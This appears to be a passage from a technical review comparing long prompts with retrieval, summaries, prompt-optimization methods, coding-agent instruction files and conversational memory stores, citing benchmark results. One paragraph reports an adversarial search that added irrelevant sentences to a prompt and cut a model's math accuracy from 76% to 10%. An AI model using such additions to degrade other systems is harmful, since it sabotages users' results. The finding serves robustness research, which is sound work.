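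The method still needs a long window, because GPT-4.1 had to read all the examples to write the sheet. It only had to do this once per task, though, and a different model can answer the questions. On most of the tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well with GPT-4.1's sheets as with many examples in its prompt. Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write each sheet in a single pass. A model with a short window might produce an equally good sheet by reading ten examples at a time and revising its notes, but they didn't test this.

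### What this leaves for long prompts

For classification, the length view's argument that a selection or summary may omit the one example that matters is weak, because retrieval selects examples after the question arrives. A 4,000-token window of examples chosen by a simple word search matched or beat 80,000 tokens of random examples on most datasets. The application needs a large store of examples and a good way to search it. The argument is stronger against summaries, which a model writes before it has seen the question. In the pronoun task, the examples contained the correct convention, but the sheet stated it incorrectly.

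A long prompt may still be the better choice for classification because it is simpler and sometimes cheaper. It needs no search system, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether similarity is the right way to choose examples. At the prices Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2, new input costs 40 times as much as cached input, so reading all 10,003 Banking-77 examples from the cache costs as much as sending about 250 newly selected ones, leaving aside any charge for storing the cache. Sending 100 selected examples costs less than half as much as reading the full cached set, but sending a tenth of the pool costs four times as much. The shorter prompt is still faster and needs less memory to hold the cache.

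For some tasks, no selection of examples could be enough. Xiao and colleagues give the example of estimating what percentage of a set of product reviews is positive, where leaving out reviews changes the answer. Demonstrations aren't usually used this way, however, since they normally teach a task that the model then applies to something new.

The case that in-context learning depends on window size is strongest when the demonstrations are worked solutions. Similarity is a poor guide to which solutions will help, processing them separately has given contradictory results, and some reasoning models, such as Qwen3 14B on geometry, improve as the number of solutions grows. However, none of these studies gave Qwen3 14B a summary of the 128 solutions in its longest prompt, or a short set chosen for the methods they use instead of the wording of their questions. Without those comparisons, the gain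 is evidence that more worked solutions can help this model, but it doesn't settle whether they all have to be in the prompt.

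## Whether elaborate prompts earn their length

Besides demonstrations, developers fill prompts with long instructions, reference works such as manuals and grammars, and lessons from a model's earlier mistakes. A model can go wrong on such a prompt long before the window is full, because it has to apply each added sentence or identify it as irrelevant.

### Improving a prompt by trial and error

A developer who sees a model fail often adds a sentence to the prompt and tries again. Several methods automate this:

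1. Run the model on practice tasks with the current prompt.
2. Collect its attempts, with their scores and any error messages.
3. Have a model work out what went wrong.
4. Revise the prompt accordingly, and repeat.

The text holds everything the system learns. The methods differ mainly in the fourth step.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that rewrites the instruction as a whole. It tests each rewrite on the same few tasks as the prompt it revises, and discards the rewrite unless the score rises. The search tended to get stuck when it always refined the prompt with the best average score, so GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation task and picks the next one to revise from among them.

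One of its prompts began as a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. The final version is roughly a page of advice on searching for what that document lacks. For example, if the document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

Over six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, a rival method that also puts demonstrations in the prompt, reached 58.7, and GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. Adding a few irrelevant sentences to a very short prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues found this by running the search in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that lower a model's score. When the search added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a short instruction,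 GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses by copying the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving an answer.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, object to rewriting because it loses details. In their example, a model kept its lessons in one text and rewrote all of it after each task. At step 60 the text had 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no lessons.

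Their own method, ACE, builds up a list of lessons. One model call attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into short entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled. An ordinary program adds the entries to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated applications such as email, and on two sets of financial questions.

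| Added to the prompt | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| As many demonstrations as fit | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| Instruction written by GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| List written by ACE | 59.4 | 81.9 |

The demonstrations could fill the whole context window, so ACE's lead apparently came more from the content of its list than from its length. In a cost test on AppWorld, ACE's prompts averaged 24,900 tokens per call, compared with 11,300 for the unimproved agent and 10,900 for GEPA. Over a whole task, ACE's input totaled about 198,000 more tokens than GEPA's. At Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the extra tokens would cost about $1.60 as new input or four cents if read from the cache.

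Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do best with long and detailed contexts. They have good evidence that details matter. When they made ACE rewrite its list instead of adding to it, its score on the easier AppWorld tasks fell from 70.3 to 56.9, not far above the 53.3 the agent scored without ACE. Their evidence for length is weaker. On one of the financial tests, ACE scored 78.6% with its list capped at 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a cap of 100,000. They acknowledge that some tasks need only a short instruction, or even a single rule.

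The useful length of a prompt seems to vary widely between tasks. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that also learns how to organize its lessons. The method produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task, and reportedly outperformed ACE with fewer tokens.

### The same methods on the same tasks

The papers that introduced GEPA and ACE have no test in common. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, from November 2026, compares both methods on five tasks with a third, TF-GRPO, which makes several attempts at each problem and stores what set the good ones apart. The researchers ran each experiment five times on small models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 8B. The baselines were a plain request to solve the problem step by step and a prompt with three successful worked examples.

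The best of the three methods significantly beat the better baseline in only 5 of the 15 combinations of task and model. Even that count may be too high, because the best method was chosen after the results were known. The table lists the five, with the score of the winning method's prompt before any practice.

| Task | Model | Better baseline | Best method | Its starting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
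| Finding a name in a list | Gemma 4 | 80.5% | 93.3% (GEPA) | 85.9% |
| Finding a name in a list | Ministral 3 | 62.0% | 71.4% (TF-GRPO) | 62.0% |
| Following instructions | Gemma 4 | 39.8% | 46.7% (GEPA) | 47.9% |
| Following instructions | Ministral 3 | 28.5% | 36.7% (GEPA) | 35.9% |
| Questions about several documents | Ministral 3 | 27.1% | 31.3% (ACE) | 28.1% |

In both instruction-following cases, GEPA's starting prompt already beat the baselines. Practice then raised Ministral's score by less than a point and lowered Gemma's by more than a point. That leaves three combinations in which the text learned from practice produced most of a significant gain.

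The methods worked best when a model's failures resembled one another. In the list task, every question asks for the name between two others, so the same advice applies to all of them. The models failed at mathematics problems in many ways, and they were poor at drawing general principles from such varied mistakes. Some of the gains came from better formatting. Ministral often gave the correct answer within a long reply, which the scoring program marked wrong, and the methods repeatedly produced a one-line instruction to answer only what the question asked.

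Small models may write poor lessons. On the easier AppWorld tasks, ACE raised Ministral's score by 4.4 points and lowered Qwen3's by 3.5. In its creators' tests, ACE had raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, by 12.5 points. But the other two methods, GEPA and TF-GRPO, brought no reliable gain on mathematics or on questions about several documents, even with Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters. That test did not include ACE, so ACE may still prove more useful with strong models.

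### Making a good prompt longer

The same researchers tested whether length can cancel out the benefit of a good prompt. They paraphrased competition mathematics problems without changing the underlying solutions, which gave them 318 pairs. For each test problem, the paraphrase and its solution served as a nearly ideal demonstration, raising accuracy well above that of prompts with no demonstration or with unrelated examples.

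They then padded the prompt, either by repeating the ideal demonstration or by adding unrelated ones. Both helped at first and then caused the drop mentioned earlier, when performance fell below every baseline. The repeated demonstration contained nothing irrelevant, so in that case the harm came from the length itself or from the repetition.

A related experiment suggests that this can happen because the model answers the wrong question. Ministral scored 68.5% on mathematics with one retrieved demonstration, in a prompt of about 3,800 tokens, and 26.5% with three, in a prompt of about 11,100. With three, 64% of its replies gave the answer to one of the demonstrations instead of the test problem, up from 15% with one. Stronger models may well avoid this mistake, and neither experiment tested additions that contain new and useful information. Still, 11,000 tokens is a short prompt by current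 standards, and a list of lessons written by ACE can easily be longer.

### A grammar book in the prompt

A long prompt is easiest to justify when it contains a reference work with information the model lacks. The best-known example is a grammar of Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave models this 500-page grammar, with a word list and example sentences, and asked for translations. The models did fairly well, though not as well as a person who had studied the same materials. People took this as evidence that a model with a long window could learn a language from a book.

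In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's translated sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The lengths count words and punctuation marks, so the model's token counts would be higher.

| Material in the prompt | Length | Into Kalamang | Into English |
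|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| A small selection of the sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, less than a fifth of the book worked as well as all of it. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the sentences and word pairs, but only 0.7 points higher than sentences with word-by-word glosses. A selection of 800 words beat the whole book when translating into Kalamang and came within a point of it when translating into English. The explanations helped somewhat on their own, perhaps because they mention many Kalamang words, but they added little once the model had the sentences.

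*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, replaced the long prompt with excerpts on 26 grammatical features. These also brought only slight improvements, although an explanation helped in a few cases.

Both Kalamang experiments used models that are now several generations old. A newer test, in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026), also answers the question more cleanly. It uses invented pairs of languages, which no model could have seen in training. Each grammar consists of exact rules for building matching sentences in the two languages. One rule might put the object before the verb in the second language, and another might match *rutsal* in the first with *bodnodfuwtad* in the second. The model receives the whole grammar and a sentence to translate,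 with no translated examples, and its translation must match the correct one exactly.

GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was small and the sentences were short. Models can therefore translate from a description alone, which Aycock and colleagues had found no evidence for. But accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from hundreds of words toward the several thousand that a human language requires, and it also fell on sentences longer than about 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference. GPT-5 had more trouble when verbs had to agree with their subjects, and it failed almost completely when the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks. Most of the models' errors were wrong words, invented words or words left untranslated.

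A larger grammar is longer, but it also has more words for the model to confuse, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. It also doesn't show whether the model needs the whole grammar. A ten-word sentence uses only a small part of the vocabulary, and a program could look up the entries for those words and send them with the general rules.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes rewarding a model for good translations made with grammar notes and dictionary entries in its prompt. The trained model also got better at using such material for languages it had not seen in training. If this result holds for frontier models, training could help them make better use of a reference work without a larger context window.

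### How many instructions a model can follow at once

Long prompts often contain dozens of rules, and a user usually wants the model to obey all of them. As with the 200 loans in the tool library, small error rates compound when everything has to be right. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed 15 kinds of instruction given one at a time. It always avoided commas when told to, but it met a required character count only 62% of the time. The typical rate was about 90%. At that rate, the model would follow ten rules at once only about one time in three, even if the rules did not interfere with one another.

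*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes a 2026 experiment by Eliav in which almost no answer from any of the five models obeyed all 80 rules, wherever the rules stood in the prompt and however Eliav formatted them. Such a low rate of perfect answers doesn't by itself mean that a long list overloads the model, because a model that obeys each rule 95% of the time would obey all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers.

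Evidence of overload has to come from how often a model follows each rule. In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov also describes, models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 given words. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Most errors were omissions. At six or seven tokens per instruction, the full list is only about 3,000 tokens long, so the context window was far from full.

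Kutomanov's own experiment measures the limit more precisely. The model copies a text of meaningless words and applies rules of the form "replace this word with that one". A program checks every replacement, and the rules can't conflict or differ in difficulty. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, kept 95% of its replacements correct with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. Nobody has published such a measurement for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose limits are probably much higher.

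Part of the difficulty in following instructions is finding them. In a test with requirements scattered over a conversation of up to 20 turns, repeating all of them at the end raised compliance by 22 points. The repetition makes the prompt longer, so a few well-placed extra tokens can be worth adding.

### Instruction files for coding agents

The most common elaborate prompt is probably the instruction file in a software project. Coding agents load a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files include information such as code structure, test commands and project conventions, so that developers don't have to explain it each time.

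Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They built 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and added 300 tasks from popular projects without them. Four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted every task both without a file and with one written by a model. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' files.

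Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files written by a model lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 20% to 23%. The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests, read more files and reasoned for longer, which explains much of the added cost. The developers' files averaged only 641 words, and their length had no significant effect. Most of the files contain overviews of the code, but these did not help the agents find the relevant files sooner.

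*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, a file that was always in the prompt, or a set of pages they could open when they wanted. Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts, respectively, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. In two of the three projects, the optional pages also held 10 to 18 times as much text as the file, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of how the instructions were delivered.

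In the near misses Khatri read, the agents failed because they introduced a bug or chose the wrong design, and no fact in the file would have prevented that. A warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem to help. With it, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this result comes from only five tasks.

Both studies judge an agent by whether its code passes tests. A file that asks for a certain style or forbids a certain library may be well worth its few hundred tokens to the developers without changing how many tests the code passes. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend that a file contain only requirements an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

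### Loading instructions when they apply

An agent can have far more instructions available than it reads at once. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several that load some instructions only when they are needed. Mistral Vibe loads a project's main instruction file at the start, but adds a folder's own instruction file only when the agent opens a file in that folder. Hermes attaches such instructions to the result of the agent's action, so the beginning of the prompt stays the same and can still be reused from the cache.

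Claude Code lets developers attach a rule to a pattern of file names. A rule against editing source documents, for instance, can load when the agent first accesses a file in the "sources" folder. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a limit of 40,000 characters for each rule file loaded this way in a 200,000-token window. That is roughly 10,000 tokens, or 5% of the window. If a rule file is longer, the agent receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest.

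If a project has 30 rule files, each with five rules and 500 tokens, loading them all at the start puts 150 rules and 15,000 tokens in the prompt. A task that involves two of the files needs only 10 rules and 1,000 tokens. Leaving out the other 14,000 tokens frees only 1.4% of a million-token window. Cutting the rules from 150 to 10 probably matters more, because models follow rules less reliably as the number of rules grows.

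This method depends on each rule having a reliable trigger. Claude Code loads a rule when the agent reads or changes a matching file, or views one with a simple command, so the agent might see the contents of matching files through a search across many files without loading the rule. Some rules have no natural trigger. Du's example is a rule never to call the production database. It has to be in the prompt before the agent considers making the call, so it belongs in the short file that loads every time.

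## Remembering conversations from the full history or from a memory store

An application can let an assistant draw on months of conversation by sending the whole record with every question, which is the full-history baseline, or by keeping the record in a memory store outside the model and sending only a few selected items. The full-history baseline needs a context window at least as long as the record. A memory store can work in a few thousand tokens, provided the store still holds the right fact and the search finds it.

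### How a memory store works

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, tested a typical store built on the open-source framework Mem0. It works in five steps:

1. Split the dialogue. A program cuts the conversation into chronological segments of at most 8,000 characters.
2. Extract facts. A small, cheap model (GPT-5 nano) reads each segment and writes short statements that make sense on their own, such as "Yoga twice a week".
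3. Reconcile them. As Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Memory*, Mem0 compares each new fact with similar stored ones, and a model decides whether to add it, update an old fact or delete one.
4. Index them. Another model turns each fact into 1,536 numbers, which locate it in a space of meanings.
5. Retrieve. For each question, a search finds the 20 closest facts, and a stronger model, called the reader, answers from those.

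In the longest test, the histories averaged 101,600 tokens. The facts extracted from each history came to about 2,900 tokens, a 35-to-1 reduction, and the system retrieved about 1,000 tokens per question.

Some stores skip the extraction. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that keeps the original messages and indexes every sentence. When a sentence matches the question, the store returns the whole message, the one before it and the two after it, because a reply such as "yes, the second one" means little on its own. An application can also search the raw messages without a special store.

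### One changed address in both designs

Suppose a user mentions in March that she lives on Oak Street. In June, while asking about curtains, she says that the windows in the new place on Harbour Road are huge. In September she asks for a plumber near her home.

With the full history, both addresses are in the prompt. The model has to find the remark about the windows, infer that she moved, and choose the newer address. It may fail if she named Oak Street twenty times and Harbour Road once, or if it misses a passing remark among 100,000 tokens.

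A store can fail at more points:

- Extraction: the model records her interest in curtains and leaves out the address.
- Reconciliation: the store adds Harbour Road without connecting it to Oak Street, so both remain as current facts. If it overwrites Oak Street instead, it can no longer answer a question about where she lived in spring.
- Timing: the store needs time to process what she said. In one test by Omri and colleagues, Mem0 took around ten seconds per session, and the slowest cases across all the stores took more than 100. A question that arrives in the meantime gets the old address.
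- Retrieval: the search ranks "lives on Oak Street" above "new place on Harbour Road" because its wording is closer to the question. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence in this way.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found a real case of this kind. A user went to yoga twice a week and later mentioned going three times. The memory store kept the old fact, so the model answered "twice a week" from the store but gave the right answer from the full history. In another case, the store had recorded an interest in art but not the dates of two museum visits. When asked how many days had passed between the visits, the model answered zero instead of seven.

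### What the tests contain

LoCoMo consists of ten long dialogues, each spread over many sessions. They average about 16,000 tokens by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's count, so a million-token window could hold all ten several times over. Researchers usually score 1,540 questions:

- 841 ask for a single fact
- 282 require several facts
- 321 concern dates or the order of events
- 96 call for an inference that goes beyond what the speakers said

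LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of conversations between a user and an assistant. *LightMem* (2025) reports about 115,000 tokens per history for the standard LongMemEval-S, and up to 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions for the larger LongMemEval-M. *WhenLoss* (2026) reports that histories in the version it uses have roughly 50 sessions and average 121,000 tokens. Some questions ask for a fact that the user or the assistant stated in one session, or for a preference the user revealed there. Others ask about facts that changed, facts scattered over several sessions, or the time between events. For 30 questions, the history doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so.

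PersonaMem v2 tests whether an assistant's replies stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences. Its histories average 23,000 tokens. In most studies using these tests, another language model grades the answers. The choice of grading model varies, so scores from separate papers are hard to compare exactly.

### Where the full history wins

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit of Bricks Technology published a comparison of the two approaches in March 2026. They had GPT-5 mini answer questions from either a memory store or the full conversation history. They also gave the full history to a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B.

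| Test | Store, GPT-5 mini | Full history, GPT-5 mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

With the same reader, the full history beat the memory store by 35 points on LoCoMo and 33 on LongMemEval, but by only seven on PersonaMem v2. The PersonaMem v2 questions are about stable preferences, which are easy to write down as separate facts, so extraction loses less of the information needed to answer them.

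On LongMemEval, the full history's advantage over the memory store disappeared when the weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the history. That comparison slightly favors the store, however, because its reader was still GPT-5 mini. GPT-OSS-120B might have scored below 49% with the store too.

The experiment tested only one kind of store and used a very cheap model to write the facts. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit warn against extending the result to memory stores in general.

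### Where stores win

Wang and colleagues report that MemMachine scored 91.7% on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1 mini as the reader, and 93.0% on LongMemEval-S with GPT-5 mini. The LongMemEval-S score is more than ten points above what Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit got by giving GPT-5 mini the full history, though the two teams used different prompts and judges.

In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the full history with seven memory stores, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to read all of them. One store was their own system, SoMem, in which an agent organizes its notes in linked documents and can check them against the original messages. SoMem scored 89.0% on LoCoMo, against 84.2% for the full history, and 76.5% on LongMemEval-S, against 65.8%. Five of the seven stores did worse than the full history on LoCoMo, and three did worse on LongMemEval-S.

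The table puts the LongMemEval results of four studies side by side. The last column gives the best other method in each study.

| Study | Reader | Full history | Mem0 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5 mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | – |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% (StateMem) |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 72.8% | 76.5% (SoMem) |
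| Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* | Qwen3 30B | 22.2% | 57.0% | 78.0% (search of raw messages) |

Mem0's scores differ by 24 points, and the full history's differ by 60. So whether a memory store scores higher than the full history depends heavily on how well the reader handles 100,000 tokens.

### The reader

The clearest evidence for this is in Wang and colleagues' own results. They compared MemMachine with the full text on EpBench, which asks about events in long invented stories. GPT-4o mini scored 71.4% with the store and 50.1% with the full text. GPT-5 mini, the stronger reader, did better with the full text, scoring 77.5% compared with 73.4% using the same store.

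In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four other weak readers scored between 19% and 38% on LongMemEval with the full history, and all four also did better with a hybrid selection of context. Oddly, Mistral scored 66.4% with only the most recent part of the history, while the other three models scored 16% or less with it.

Zhou and colleagues kept only the latest 100,000 tokens of the full history, so their reader never received some of the answers. But the cut removed only a small part of a typical history and can hardly explain a score of 22.2%.

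GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, did worse with the full history than the older GPT-5 mini, but Fu and colleagues had switched its reasoning off. It scored only 42.1% on questions about time and 51.1% on questions that combine sessions, and both kinds of question often require counting or calculation. SoMem's reader could search and read for up to 20 rounds before answering, while the full-history reader had to answer in one pass, so some of SoMem's lead may come from the extra steps.

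### What extraction loses

Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Queensland, tested whether extracting facts helps by comparing six stores with a plain search that returned ten raw messages per question. None of the six beat the best plain search, which scored 78.0% on LongMemEval-S from prompts of about 1,800 tokens. The best store, LightMem, scored 64.0%. Plain search depended heavily on the search model, and scored only 63.2% with an older one.

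They then tested whether failures came from building the store or from searching it. They used labels that mark where each answer is to bypass the search and give the reader exactly the stored items that came from the right messages. If the reader still failed more often than with the original messages, the store had lost something when it was built. Four of the six stores, including Mem0 and LightMem, remained well below the original messages in this test. For the changed address, this would mean that Harbour Road never reached the store in usable form. The other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, had kept nearly everything, but their accuracy was 21 to 22 points lower with an ordinary search. In their case, Harbour Road would be in the store, but the search would fail to find it.

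Plain search had a similar loss, so better search would help all these methods. Stores did have one recurring advantage in identifying questions the history couldn't answer. On such questions, the best store scored 7 points higher than plain search on LongMemEval-S and 15 points higher on another test.

SoMem's results also favor keeping the original messages. Its accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 89.0% to 80.3% without access to them, but only to 86.0% without the organized notes, still above the 84.2% reached with the full history. MemMachine, which also keeps the originals, reached 92.2% on LongMemEval-S with about 5,200 input tokens per question, less than a twentieth of the full history. Wang and colleagues found that changes to retrieval, such as returning 30 messages instead of 20, raised accuracy more than indexing by sentence did.

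But compression can work. Wang and colleagues cite a system by the company Mastra that condenses the conversation into a dated log and keeps the whole log in the window, without using search. It reportedly scored 94.9% on LongMemEval with GPT-5 mini. Unlike a list of undated facts, a dated log would preserve the order of the two addresses.

### The kind of question

The best method also varies by question type. The table gives Fu and colleagues' results on LongMemEval-S, all with GPT-6 Luna.

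| Question about | Full history | Mem0 | LightMem | SoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed | 92.3% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| Something the user said | 90.0% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Something the assistant said | 96.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 99.1% |
| A preference | 53.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Several sessions | 51.1% | 60.9% | 75.6% | 58.7% |
| Dates and durations | 42.1% | 62.4% | 71.8% | 73.3% |

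The full history did best on questions about changed facts, although stores that update their records are supposed to be good at these. Mem0 scored only slightly lower, so the yoga case is not typical of every Mem0 setup. LightMem probably scored 25.0% because, in Zhou and colleagues' description, it processes only what the user says, so an assistant's earlier recommendation would be missing. Only about 30 of the 500 questions test preferences, so a difference of a few points there means little.

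A developer can thus make either design look better by choosing the test. An assistant that mostly needs to recall preferences may do well with short extracted facts, but one that must repeat its own earlier advice needs a record of both sides of the conversation.

### Who ran the comparison

MemVerge makes MemMachine and employs everyone who wrote its paper. They write that memory stores outperform the full history on LoCoMo even when the conversation fits in the window. But in their own table, GPT-5 mini scored higher with the full history (91.7%) than with MemMachine (90.5%). Their 93.0% on LongMemEval comes from the best of a dozen configurations tried on the same 500 questions, so MemMachine would probably score somewhat lower on new ones.

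Competitors' products tend to do worse in such papers. Wang and colleagues take Mem0's LoCoMo score of 66.9% from published figures, whereas Fu and colleagues measured 80.3% with a newer model. University researchers also have reasons to favor a system they designed. Zhou and colleagues didn't include a memory store of their own in the comparison, so their finding in favor of plain search is more credible. However, they report the full-history comparison only for a weak model, so their study doesn't show whether plain search beats a strong model that reads the full history.

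### Histories of a million tokens and more

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a test with 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Language models wrote each conversation from one continuous storyline, with a fixed user, family and timeline. Earlier tests often joined unrelated sessions, which makes the relevant part easy to pick out. BEAM's 2,000 questions cover ten abilities, including spotting contradictions, putting events in order and following an instruction given long before. Human reviewers selected the valid questions.

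The researchers compared using the full history, a search that returned five exchanges, and their own system, LIGHT. LIGHT combines search with the latest messages and a running set of notes, which it condenses to 15,000 tokens whenever they pass 30,000. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two models with million-token windows.

| History length | Llama 4 Maverick, full | Search | LIGHT | Gemini 2.0 Flash, full | Search | LIGHT |
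|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| 500,000 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 25.9 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 19.9 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| 10 million | 10.4 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 19.2 |

At 10 million tokens, the "full" history is only the latest part that fits in the window, so the sharp drop there mostly reflects missing text. Llama's score with the full history hardly changed up to a million tokens. At that length, it was lower than with plain search entirely because of questions that have no answer in the conversation, on which Llama scored 22 with the full history and 74 with search. The two methods were almost equal over the other nine abilities, and LIGHT led both by about six points. But search was better on changed facts at a million tokens. Llama scored 34 with search and 16 with the full history, and Gemini scored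 28 and 11.

These scores are low for every method, and the models are old. Fu and colleagues used only the shortest BEAM conversations, where GPT-6 Luna scored 50.9 with the full history, 49.0 with Mem0 and 54.0 with SoMem. Wang and colleagues left the 1.5-million-token version of LongMemEval for future work. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested up to a million tokens in *MemOnce*. They altered a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, to store text in compact form and load only the relevant parts. The altered model scored almost 6% higher on average across five memory tests than the version that read everything.

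Strong new models could make a memory store less necessary when the full history fits in their context windows. On MRCR, the test with several similar requests, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 32.3% with the full text and 81.4% with retrieval. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to solving MRCR without a store, though possibly on a different version of the test. When the history is longer than the window, an application has to leave something out, however good the model is.

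### What each question costs

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also compared prices. With the full history, the first question pays for the whole text and later ones get the cached rate, a tenth of the normal input price. With the store, the application pays once to extract the facts and then a little for each question. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, the cost of N questions in US cents is roughly

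full history: 2.65 + 0.36 × (N − 1)

store: 4.37 + 0.13 × N

The store begins almost two cents behind and gains 0.23 cents with each further question, so it becomes cheaper at the tenth.

| Questions | Full history | Store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65¢ | 4.50¢ |
| 5 | 4.08¢ | 5.02¢ |
| 10 | 5.88¢ | 5.68¢ |
| 20 | 9.47¢ | 7.00¢ |

The turning point falls only from 13 questions for a 30,000-token history to 9 for a 500,000-token one, because the costs of extraction and rereading both grow in proportion to the history's length.

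Caching has a much larger effect. Without it, every question about the full history would cost 2.65 cents, and the store would be cheaper from the second question. Providers don't keep cached text indefinitely, so someone who asks one question a day, a common way to use an assistant with long-term memory, may pay the full price each time. However, the calculation assumes that the history stays fixed. In a continuing conversation, processing new messages adds to the store's cost.

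This store saves little money for the accuracy it loses. After 20 questions it has saved two and a half cents, but at the LongMemEval scores a model using it would have answered about 10 correctly, compared with 16 or 17 using the full history. The store's cost per correct answer falls below the full history's only after about 36 questions.

The break-even point also depends on the price of the model that answers the questions. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, reading 100,000 tokens for the first time costs 80 cents. If a cheap model still extracts the facts for about four cents, the memory store is cheaper from the first question.

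Plain search of the raw messages avoids the cost of extraction. At the prices Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid, indexing the messages would cost about 0.2 cents, and a question with 1,800 tokens of retrieved text would cost little more than a question to the memory store. Elaborate stores also take time to build. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on one powerful graphics processor, Mem0 needed about 42 minutes and 418 model calls per LongMemEval history, and A-Mem needed more than three and a half hours.

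Once the memory store exists, answering from it is much faster than using the full history. With histories of about 360,000 tokens, Omri and colleagues measured roughly 38 seconds per question for GPT-4.1 mini with the full history and less than a tenth of a second with Mem0. That difference may matter more to a user waiting for a reply than a fraction of a cent.

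## Agents whose work outgrows the window

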